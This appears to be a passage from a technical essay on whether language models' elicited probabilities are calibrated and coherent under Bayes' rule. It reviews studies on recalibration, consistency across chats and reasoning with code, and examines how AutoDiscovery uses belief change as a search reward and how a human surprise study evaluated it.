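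Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning pushed nearly all the token probability onto one option in many models, though not in Mistral's. Reasoning models varied by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and also put nearly all the probability on it, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept their probabilities spread out. Müller and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, since the developers don't publish their full training methods.

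Harder questions generally make calibration worse. In the same study, token probabilities had a higher ECE on multi-step mathematics and graduate-level science than on factual recall. Zollo and colleagues found that the errors of token and stated probabilities grew substantially as accuracy fell. AutoDiscovery's hypotheses are probably more like the harder questions, because they concern dataset-specific patterns that no textbook describes. A low ECE on trivia questions would therefore be weak evidence that AutoDiscovery's elicited priors are calibrated.

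### What the 95% interval covers

If the model answers "true" 30 times out of 30, the 95% interval for the rate at which it says "true" is 0.888 to 0.999. This interval does not contain the truth value of H, which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false).

The credible interval doesn't limit how often statements with unanimous "true" answers are actually true. In the ten-statement example, four statements got 30 "true" answers and three of them were true, a share of 0.75. A model that repeats the same mistake 30 times gets the same interval as one that gives 30 correct answers. Extra calls don't fix this, since with 300 unanimous answers the interval runs from 0.988 to 1.000, which is even further from 0.75.

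A model's answers are independent of each other given the model and the prompt, but not given the truth of H. If 30 witnesses, each right 70% of the time and with independent errors, all call H true, even odds become more than 100 billion to one in its favour. If one such witness calls H true 30 times, the odds are still only 7 to 3. Thirty calls to a model that always gives the same answer are like the single witness. When the model reasons afresh each time, some errors differ between calls, but anything it has learned wrongly affects every call.

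Models give the same wrong answer in every sample often enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger, and that four representative error-detection methods all had clear trouble with them.

Asking the model for an interval directly has not worked well either. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each answer included a 95% interval. Depending on the model and its reasoning effort, these intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. More reasoning effort generally widened the intervals but didn't consistently improve coverage.

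Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They used 30% of the questions to compare each error with the width of the model's interval and find the factor by which the intervals had to widen to contain 95% of the true values. They then widened the remaining intervals by that factor, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The method works because the true value of a population statistic can lie inside an interval. A yes/no hypothesis is either true or false, so an interval for its probability contains the truth only if it reaches 0 or 1. An experimenter could use conformal prediction for the share of reasonable analyses that support H, but only after running enough analyses to measure that share for many hypotheses.

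### Recalibrating on questions with known answers

To recalibrate the elicited priors themselves, an experimenter can collect them for statements whose truth is known and fit a map from measured numbers to observed frequencies. A logistic map, also called Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers:

log-odds of truth = a + b × log-odds of the elicited prior mean

A value of b below 1 pulls extreme numbers towards the middle, and a shifts all the numbers up or down. Using the prior mean instead of the raw share avoids infinite log-odds when all the answers are the same.

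An isotonic map assumes only that the probability of truth never falls as the measured number rises. The fit starts with the share of true statements at each measured number. Wherever a number has a lower share than the number below it, the fit merges the two and uses the average of their shares.

The table applies both maps to the ten statements. The best-fitting logistic map has a = −0.28 and b = 0.35.

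| "True" answers | Elicited prior mean | Share actually true | Logistic map | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The isotonic map copies the shares exactly because they are already in order. It therefore gives a probability of zero to any future hypothesis with no "true" answers, based on two statements. The logistic map gives less extreme probabilities because all ten statements help set its two parameters. With hundreds of known answers, the isotonic map becomes safer, and it can fit shapes that the logistic map can't.

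Recalibration rescales the numbers but can't add information. Zollo and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to token probabilities on 400 questions, using agreement between two sampled answers in place of known answers. ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647. Müller and colleagues make the same point about collapsed scores. If GPT-4o gives 30 "true" answers to most hypotheses, a map can replace 0.97 with 0.72 for all of them, but it can't pick out the false ones.

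The questions with known answers also have to resemble the new ones closely. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the map on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the original token probabilities.

Suitable questions are hard to find for AutoDiscovery. The model may have read about published findings during training, which would make its answers more accurate on those than on new hypotheses. Hypotheses from earlier runs are more similar to new ones, but each was labelled "supported" or "unsupported" based on one program's outcome, so a map fitted to those labels would predict test results, which can differ from the truth. A search that favours surprises also collects hypotheses on which the model was wrong, so a map fitted to them would understate the model's reliability on hypotheses in general. A random sample of proposed hypotheses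 would be a better basis.

### Separate maps before and after the evidence

A calibration map fitted to answers from one prompt may not suit another. When every sampled answer is "true", the model might be right 72% of the time if the prompt contains no evidence and 95% of the time if it includes a regression table.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the probability a model assigns to an answer can depend heavily on the prompt. They tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 settings. In each setting they kept the model's answers fixed and measured their token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Compared with the model's accuracy, the probabilities were too low in 18 settings after the bare question and too high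 in all 20 after the original prompt. A map that corrected one set of probabilities would therefore move the other further from the model's accuracy.

The ranking of the answers also changed. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so no rescaling could turn one set of scores into the other. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Kim and Kang scored written answers rather than true/false verdicts, so the effect may be larger or smaller in AutoDiscovery, but AutoDiscovery's two prompts differ at least as much as theirs.

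Fitting the posterior map requires a source of truth other than the test the model has just read. Otherwise a model that repeats the test result will appear perfectly calibrated, even if the test was badly designed. The experimenter could show the model a test on half of a dataset and check its answers against the other half, or use findings that other researchers have tried to replicate.

### False and hidden surprises

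A miscalibrated prior affects which results look surprising. Suppose that, for one model, hypotheses with 30 "true" answers before the evidence are true 65% of the time. After the evidence, hypotheses with 30 "true" answers are true 97% of the time, and those with 15 are true 50% of the time. The table uses the June 2026 rule, which counts a change of at least 0.3 as a surprise.

| "True" answers before → after | Change in share | Recalibrated probabilities | Recalibrated change |
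|---|---|---|---|
| 30 → 15 | −0.50 | 0.65 → 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 30 → 30 | 0.00 | 0.65 → 0.97 | +0.32 |

In the top row, the raw counts show a large surprise, but most of the change comes from an inflated prior. Judging by the model's track record, such hypotheses fail about a third of the time. In the bottom row, the test settled a fairly open question, but the raw counts show no change because they were already at their maximum.

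Which column is right depends on whose surprise the experimenter wants to measure. If the model really was almost certain of H, then the −0.50 is a faithful record of its change of mind, and recalibrating would hide it. The recalibrated column describes an observer who knows how often the model is right. That observer is more useful to someone looking for discoveries. (Whether specialists share AutoDiscovery's surprises is a separate empirical question.)

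A prior can also mislead because it leaves out available information. In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues noted that AutoDiscovery elicits each prior without using anything learned earlier in the same run. They elicited the priors again with the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results in the prompt, using GPT-5-mini on five datasets with 200 hypotheses per run. The average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to about 53, and they call the 37.5% that disappeared spurious.

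That percentage is a net figure. About 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, while new ones appeared, equal in number to 16% of the originals. So the added information often brought the prior closer to the model's eventual view, but sometimes moved it further away. The comparison is with the model's own later belief, so it doesn't show whether the new priors are closer to the truth. If the model misread a test result, a prior closer to the resulting mistaken belief would count as an improvement.

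## Whether models revise their judgements as Bayes' rule requires

A model is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Checking coherence, unlike checking calibration, doesn't require knowing which statements are true. A coherent model may still be wrong. For example, it could give 0.9 to a false statement and 0.1 to its negation.

### Four checks

The simplest check is whether the probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1. The model imagined earlier fails because it answered "true" to H at a rate of 0.80 and to not-H at a rate of 0.40, which add up to 1.20.

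A second check compares the prior with the posterior the model should expect. Let E stand for "the test supports H". Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

A test result can change the probability a model gives a claim, but the average probability after the test, weighted by how likely the model rates each result, should equal the probability before it. If the average were higher, the model should already have raised its probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applied this rule to patients' age groups and similar attributes, and found that no model was consistently the best at following it.

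Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter unless the order is itself informative, as in a trend over time. If one result favours H by 3 to 1 and an independent result favours not-H by 2 to 1, even odds become 3 to 2 in favour of H whichever comes first. Earlier research cited in *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt. In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues gave the model 25 earlier findings, and a user could easily test for this effect by shuffling those findings and asking again.

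Finally, the change in log-odds should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log-odds after − log-odds before = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Only this last check tests the size of an update. A model that ignores all evidence can pass the other three.

### Running a check on yes/no answers

A user of boolean sampling can run the expected-posterior check before testing a hypothesis. For the hurricane hypothesis, the user writes two mock reports, one in which the planned test supports H and one in which it doesn't, and collects four batches of 30 answers. The counts here are invented.

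| Statement put to the model | "True" answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| H, with no evidence | 21 | 0.70 |
| H, after the supporting report | 27 | 0.90 |
| H, after the opposing report | 6 | 0.20 |
| "The test will support H" | 15 | 0.50 |

The expected posterior is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.55, which is 0.15 below the prior share. Chance could easily produce this gap, because its standard error is about 0.11. With 300 calls per batch, the standard error would fall to 0.04, and the same gap would be convincing evidence of a failure. Keeping the batches at 30 and averaging the gap over 100 hypotheses would take ten times as many calls as that, but it would reveal any general tendency for the expected posterior to be too high or too low.

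Answer frequencies can also fail this check even when the model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.60 in H, would move to 0.90 after a supporting report and 0.40 after an opposing one, and gives the supporting report a probability of 0.40. These beliefs are coherent because 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60. But if the model answers "true" whenever its belief is above one half, its share of "true" answers about H is 1 before the report, 1 after a supporting report and 0 after an opposing one. Its share for whether the report will be supporting is 0. The expected posterior calculated from these shares is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, while the prior is 1, the largest possible gap. The check tests both the model's beliefs and how it answers, so stated probabilities suit the check better than answer frequencies.

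The check on H and not-H is easier to pass, because a threshold at one half or a low temperature pushes the two shares apart by equal amounts and leaves their sum at 1.

Running the expected-posterior check on AutoDiscovery's pooled posteriors would make the model look more consistent with Bayes' rule than it is, because averaging the later answers with the earlier ones roughly halves any gap between the prior and the expected posterior.

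### Larger models and the size of updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the log-odds rule using token probabilities. In one example, a text about literature ends with "My favourite author is". They read the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words to get the prior odds. They then added a sentence in which the speaker prefers social observers and read the two probabilities again to get the posterior odds. For the likelihoods, they put each author's name first and read the probability of the sentence about social observers.

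They did this for 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of options. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation, across all these combinations, between the change in log-odds and the log-likelihood ratio. The table gives the results for a small and a large model from each of five families. The gradient is the slope of the line relating actual to expected updates, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

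| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

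The BCC rose with model size almost everywhere, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91. But the BCC is itself a correlation, so it ignores scale, and a model that made every update half as large as it should would still have a BCC of 1. The gradients show that all of the models updated too little. With Qwen's gradient of 0.48, evidence that favours one author by 10 to 1 shifts the odds by only about 3 to 1. Imran and colleagues link the shortfall to the low probability of the evidence phrases, but errors in the measured likelihoods would also lower the gradients.

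These models had only been pretrained, and the largest had under 15 billion parameters. They were also predicting what a speaker would write next, which is quite different from judging whether a hypothesis is true. Imran and colleagues leave open whether token probabilities reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

Models trained to follow instructions can err in the other direction. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn of a conversation. After each stage they asked for a prediction of the next flip and read the token probability of heads. The correct answer comes from the same Beta-Bernoulli rule that AutoDiscovery uses, so 75 heads in 100 flips should give 76/102, or 0.745. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished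 better between coins with different biases, but their predictions were often too close to 0 or 1.

The larger models may have inferred the coin's bias correctly but given token probabilities that don't match it. The prompt "Predict the next flip" calls for one of two words, and a model that always picks the likelier side would give heads a token probability near 1 for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Judged by token probability alone, this looks the same as an excessive update.

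*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, an earlier paper by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, found that models in a coin experiment broadly followed Bayesian updates and that most deviations came from poor priors. Samanta and colleagues think such agreement depends heavily on the circumstances. The smaller models in their study could give visibly different estimates depending on whether the same flips arrived one at a time or all in one prompt.

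A second task measured inference and prediction separately. The models saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and then predicted the user's rating of another film. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the total-variation distance from the correct probabilities fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for the user's type but rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for the predicted rating. Some distance was inevitable, because the models received only average ratings for each type while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. A model can therefore become better at inferring what the evidence implies and still give a final answer further from what Bayes' rule gives.

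### Separate chats and a single chat

AutoDiscovery collects its answers in separate requests. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether judgements collected this way are consistent with each other. They used questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark to build 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. An event can't be less probable than another event it includes. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

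These are some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins | 55% |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% |
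| At least 1,000 deaths in direct India–Pakistan conflict before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

A bookmaker can guarantee that anyone who bets at such prices loses. Given its prices for the election, Gemini would buy one ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.05, and the bookmaker would pay out only 1, on the winning ticket. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and one exists whenever probabilities break the basic axioms.

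When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry, Melo and Gal suggest that the models have learned the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across chats.

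The first figure probably overstates the problem, because the test counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models answered at temperature 0.7. Jhang found that stated probabilities moved by 2 to 10 points on average between repeats of the same question, so some violations would appear even if both questions had identical wording. Asking each question twice would supply a baseline. The single-chat figure may understate the problem, since a model that has just written 50% can get the second answer by subtraction, whether or not it has a settled view of the election.

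The separate-chat result is the one that applies to boolean sampling. Part of any measured change in belief may come from the same inconsistency that makes Gemini give one event probabilities of both 3% and 10%. More samples won't remove the part that comes from wording, and adding evidence to the request necessarily changes its wording.

### Why not collect all the answers in one chat?

An experimenter might want to ask for all 30 answers in a single chat if that makes the model more coherent. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer the same question repeatedly while seeing their previous answers. Those answers add no new information about the question, so the probabilities should on average stay where they started, which is called the martingale property. They can vary within a single run but should not drift in a predictable direction. *Are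 Large Language Models Bayesian?* had already reported violations of this property in artificial tasks.

Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Its average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a set of common-sense questions, its accuracy fell from 78% when it answered in the usual way to 50% when Kim and colleagues used the frequencies in its long runs of answers. Putting five independently sampled answers at the start of the prompt removed most of the shift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

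Separate requests avoid this drift completely, which is an advantage of AutoDiscovery's design, but they don't show how the model responds to actual evidence. Stability also doesn't guarantee calibration. The five starting answers increased the expected calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20 on the common-sense questions, but reduced it from 0.18 to 0.13 on a general-knowledge test.

Taking part in a conversation can also bias how a model interprets evidence. In another part of *BayesBench*, models judged whether the author of a Reddit post was at fault in a personal conflict. They assigned less blame when they had been advising the author throughout than when they had only read the facts. A model might likewise judge a hypothesis too favourably if it had proposed the hypothesis and designed the test in the same chat.

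A better compromise is to start a new chat for each sample and ask for two stated probabilities, one before the evidence and one after. Thirty chats would yield 30 independent pairs. The model could take its first answer into account when giving its second, and the spread between chats would still show how repeatable the change is. However, the model may keep the second number close to the first just for consistency.

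### Reasoning and code

Filbry, Melo and Gal then gave models a sequence of experiments in two settings and, after each experiment, compared the models' probabilities with an exact Bayesian calculation. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify an animal, and the Bayesian calculation used the model's own judgements of how each animal would answer each question. In ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from laboratory measurements. The prompt gave the prior and the exact distribution of every property for every protein, so there was one correct posterior.

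A small example from the paper has four proteins, all equally likely at first, and one measurement of −1.4657. The measured property follows a bell curve with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43 for a protein called Xylocorein, and one with mean 0.94 and variance 0.81 for Nebulase. The densities at the measured value are 0.354 and 0.012, a ratio of about 29 to 1, and the other two proteins are practically ruled out. The correct probability of Xylocorein is therefore about 29/30, or 0.967.

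Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave probabilities of 0.643 to Xylocorein and 0.357 to Nebulase. It favoured the correct one, but at odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, which is about a sixth of the correct update on the log-odds scale. With reasoning, it wrote out the densities, applied Bayes' rule and gave Xylocorein 0.967.

The full experiments followed the same pattern. All five models tested without reasoning diverged from the correct posterior after a few experiments. Since they also chose which experiment to run next, their errors accumulated, and the probability they assigned to the true answer ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. Reasoning brought the three models that supported it close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld. The remaining errors there were arithmetic mistakes or answers that were cut off. The models also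 spent thousands of tokens rechecking results that were already right. Reasoning helped less in 20 Questions, though Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) likewise found that extended reasoning greatly improved inference from evidence but helped much less with choosing what evidence to collect.

In the hard version, the likelihood has no formula because of how the properties depend on each other, so the practical way to estimate it is by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities for a four-protein example after two experiments.

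| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

In the first column, Gemini described the simulation it needed but made up the output, because it had no way to run code. In the second, it simplified too much and assigned a probability of zero to each of two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and all its answers were within about one percentage point of the correct values.

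### When nobody supplies the likelihoods

ProteinWorld gives the model the exact probability of each result under each hypothesis. Real hypotheses rarely come with these probabilities. Suppose a regression on the hurricane data finds a correlation of 0.05 between name femininity and damage, with a standard error of 0.10. If H means that the true correlation is 0.1, the result is as probable under H as under no correlation, and a prior of 0.70 should stay at 0.70. If H means that the true correlation is 0.3, the result is 20 times as probable under no correlation as under H, and the prior should fall to 0.10. The hypothesis is only that femininity "predicts" damage, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine the answer until someone decides how strong the correlation has to be.

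Researchers can instead ask the model for the likelihoods, but an update that is coherent with them may still be a bad one if they are inaccurate. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked models whether a person who had performed surgery was a doctor or a nurse. People in an earlier study had allowed that some nurses perform surgery. The models treated this as practically impossible, so the Bayesian posterior for "doctor" was 100%. Claude's final answer was closer to that figure than GPT-4o's, so it was more coherent, but its near-certainty is justified only if nurses almost never perform surgery.

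Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examined this problem more generally using an "information processing gap", which measures how far a model's posterior departs from the one Bayes' rule gives from its own prior and likelihoods. Some ways of having a model process evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong in places.

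Exact Bayesian updating can give a worse answer than a cruder update when the model misjudges the likelihood ratio. For example, with a prior of 0.78 for H and a result that is five times as probable if H is false, the correct posterior is 0.41. A model that estimates the ratio as 50 and updates exactly ends at 0.07. A model that makes the same mistake but moves its log-odds only half as far ends at 0.33, which is much closer. Murphy's forecasting system became less accurate with an explicit Bayesian step, possibly for the same reason.

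### Does the update have to happen outside the model?

Agarwal and colleagues justified their pooled update by arguing that a language model can't do its own Bayesian updating, citing the lifespan test as evidence. Newer results largely support this claim for GPT-4o when it answers in one word. Every model that Filbry, Melo and Gal tested without reasoning updated badly, even when the prompt included the likelihoods.

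The argument is much weaker for reasoning models such as GPT-5-mini, which Agarwal and colleagues used in June 2026. Filbry, Melo and Gal also rebuilt BED-LLM, a 20 Questions system that asks the model only for individual likelihoods and does all the updating in outside code. They compared it with a plain prompt that left everything to the model. With three recent reasoning models, the plain prompt did as well as BED-LLM and sometimes better. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the current beliefs outside the model, because judgements from separate chats aren't automatically consistent with each other.

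Recording a model's beliefs is different from changing them with a formula. Even when a model needs outside help with the arithmetic, it needs help applying Bayes' rule, which the pooled update doesn't provide because it is an average. Neither the model nor the formula can provide a hypothesis precise enough to have a likelihood. If AutoDiscovery's hypotheses specified a minimum effect, such as a correlation of 0.2, and a plausible range above it, a reasoning model with access to Python could calculate how strongly each test result counts for or against them.

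## Using belief change to direct a search for hypotheses

AutoDiscovery uses changes in belief to decide what to test next. Each round starts from a branch of earlier experiments. In the hurricane data, a branch might begin by testing whether feminine names predict damage, then repeat the test on severe storms only. The system shows a model the plans and results along that branch and asks it for a new experiment, then for a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. Another agent gets up to six attempts to write a working test, and the system turns the resulting change in belief into a reward.

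The new hypothesis and every earlier one on its branch share the credit for this reward. To choose where to grow the tree next, Monte Carlo tree search gives each branch a score:

average reward + C × √(2 ln N_parent / N)

N is the number of visits to the branch, and N_parent is the number of visits to the hypothesis it grew from. The first term favours branches that have produced surprisals, and the second favours branches with few visits. Suppose branch A has produced 9 surprisals in 30 visits, branch B has produced 2 in 10, and their parent has 50 visits. With C = 1, A scores 0.81 and B scores 1.08, so the search tries B again despite its lower success rate. With C = 0, the search would be greedy and choose A.

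The belief measure affects the original search only through this choice of branch. The model is prompted to generate creative and interesting experiments, with no mention of surprise or belief. So the reward can help only if hypotheses generated from a surprising branch are more likely to be surprising.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues changed the selection rule because their trees were growing wide but shallow. With the new rule, the search goes deeper into promising branches and produces more complex hypotheses. They also began running several experiments at once, so 500 experiments took about eight hours, the same time 100 had taken before.

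### How many surprises the search found

The main evaluation used 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset and GPT-4o as the model. Agarwal and colleagues compared their tree search with four alternatives:

- independent sampling, which ignores earlier results
- a single chain of experiments, each following from the last
- greedy search
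- beam search, which keeps the best 8 of 64 candidates at each level

Tree search found 5% to 29% more surprisals than these alternatives, not counting duplicates, and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

Much of this advantage may come from proposing fewer duplicates. When Agarwal and colleagues counted all unique hypotheses, surprising or not, the search methods compared similarly. With o4-mini in place of GPT-4o, tree search and greedy search found equal numbers of surprisals. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning models repeat themselves less. Because all the methods used the same definition of surprisal, the comparison tests ways of searching and gives little information about whether the belief measure is a good reward.

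The AutoDiscovery paper also tested a program that ran simple statistical analyses on up to a million subsets of the data in under ten minutes, whereas AutoDiscovery took an average of 75 seconds per hypothesis. A language model then put the program's findings into words and judged them. This produced an average of 109 unique surprisals, but the program needed some manual setup for each dataset and its findings were shallow.

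### Why the count can't validate the measure

AutoDiscovery searches for surprisals, and the evaluation counts them, so an error in the belief measure can raise both the reward and the final score. For example, under the original crossing rule, a model that is evenly divided on a hypothesis and ignores the evidence still produces a surprisal about 35% of the time. If one branch consists of such hypotheses and another produces genuine reversals 20% of the time, the search will come to favour the first branch, and the total number of surprisals will rise because of noise in the measure.

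The tests can also be wrong. Suppose 300 of the 500 hypotheses in a run describe relationships that don't exist, and each test of those 300 has a 5% chance of finding a relationship anyway. The run would then produce about 15 false findings. A model that rightly doubted those 15 hypotheses and then accepted the test results would register a surprisal for each. Better priors don't prevent these false surprisals, and may increase the proportion of surprisals that are false, because a well-informed model has fewer real surprises left to find.

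Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments from one dataset by hand and judged about 98% of both the plans and the code to be valid. This is good evidence that the programs tested what they were meant to test, but it doesn't show that the findings would hold in new data.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) offers a standard of truth that doesn't depend on any model's beliefs. Its benchmark has 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted causal mechanisms. A discovery system gets only the data and the name of an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. The evaluator checks a hypothesis by changing the relevant variables in the hidden simulation that generated the data and measuring the effect on the outcome. The best system in the study got 47% of its distinct hypotheses right and recovered 51% of the planted mechanisms. The standard is strict, since a hypothesis normally has to give the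 effect size to within 10%, but the result shows that hypotheses that look well supported by the data can often fail a causal test.

An experimenter could use such datasets to check AutoDiscovery's elicited posteriors. If only 60% of the hypotheses with a posterior mean near 0.9 were true, many of the system's surprisals would be belief changes in the wrong direction.

### Whether people were surprised too

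The human study provides the strongest evidence that AutoDiscovery's surprises mean something outside the model. Agarwal and colleagues ran the search on four datasets with four different rewards. One reward was Bayesian surprise, and for the other three they asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers. People with a master's or PhD in a scientific or technical subject then rated the resulting hypotheses.

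| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interest rating | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The paper says the study covered "500+ hypotheses" in one place and 1,620 in another. Majumder and Agarwal also put the number at more than 500. Three people rated each hypothesis, so there were most likely 540 hypotheses and 1,620 sets of ratings. Each survey contained 20 hypotheses, and 540 would fill exactly 27 surveys.

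The 540 hypotheses cover all four rewards. If each reward contributed a quarter, the 67% for Bayesian surprise rests on 135 hypotheses, and its 95% interval runs from 59% to 75%. If it rested on all 540, the interval would run from 63% to 71%. Both intervals are far above the figures for the other rewards, which range from 11% to 21%.

Agarwal and colleagues also report results by the raters' familiarity with the dataset: 64% for low familiarity, 66% for medium and 62% for high. The overall result of 67% is higher than all three, so it can't be their average and must come from a different calculation, perhaps a majority vote among each hypothesis's three raters.

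### How the study measured human surprise

Survey participants saw one hypothesis at a time and used four sliders from 0 to 1 to rate their belief in it, its usefulness to them, its usefulness to science and how interesting it was. They didn't see the test results or rate their belief again, so the study did not measure how people's beliefs changed, which AutoDiscovery does measure in a model.

Agarwal and colleagues don't explain how they turned the belief slider into a surprise rating. The most natural way would be to compare it with the test result, so that someone who set the slider to 0.8 for a hypothesis that the data refuted would count as surprised. This is a reasonable substitute, but it assumes that the person would have accepted the test and changed their mind.

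If that was the rule, the comparison between rewards was uneven. For example, suppose both the model and the raters expect 100 hypotheses to be true, and 20 of them fail their tests. A reward for results that contradict the model's expectation selects those 20, all of which surprise the raters. A reward based only on how interesting each hypothesis sounds doesn't use the test results, so about 20% of the hypotheses it selects surprise the raters. The first reward does much better, even though the only information it uses about the model's belief is whether the model expects each hypothesis to be true or false.

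The large gap in the table could therefore come mostly from using the test result, and little from repeated sampling or the Beta distribution. A fairer comparison would be to ask the model to state one probability before the test and reward results that contradict it. If that also reached 67%, the 30 yes/no answers would be unnecessary for this purpose.

Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but they required only a degree in a broad field such as engineering or natural sciences, not expertise in the dataset's subject. Raters typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, or about a minute on each hypothesis and its four sliders. Still, the result was similar for raters who said they knew the subject well, so it doesn't seem to depend on unfamiliarity.

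The study suggests that a model and educated people often share expectations, which is valuable for a search. It doesn't test how strong the model's beliefs are, because priors of 16 and 30 "true" answers out of 30 both lean toward "true". Bayesian surprise also didn't lead to hypotheses that people rated as more interesting or useful, although they gave those ratings without knowing the test results.

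### Priors that ignore earlier findings

Suppose AutoDiscovery has found that feminine names don't predict damage from hurricanes in general. A person following the research would hardly be surprised if it then found that they don't predict damage from severe hurricanes either. But the original system elicits the second prior without taking the first result into account, so it can record the same surprise twice.

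In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested how common this is by showing experts hypotheses from neuroscience and social science, each with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The experts changed their stated belief in about half the cases. Among the hypotheses AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, the experts judged earlier findings informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 18% to 44% and 13% to 42%). The paper describes these hypotheses as substantially implied by earlier discoveries, but a finding can be informative about a hypothesis without implying it. The appendix that should describe the study is still a placeholder, so the number of experts and the exact questions are unknown.

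The net drop of about 37% in surprisals, from 85.1 per run, came from putting the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues also tried two other ways of supplying earlier findings, and both produced smaller drops.

| Earlier findings in the prompt | Fewer surprisals |
|---|---|
| The 25 most similar | 31.8 |
| All of them | 28.2 |
| A selection by Mem0, a memory system | 23.5 |

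In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, including 5 similar findings as context worked about as well as including 25, and both worked better than including 1 or 50.

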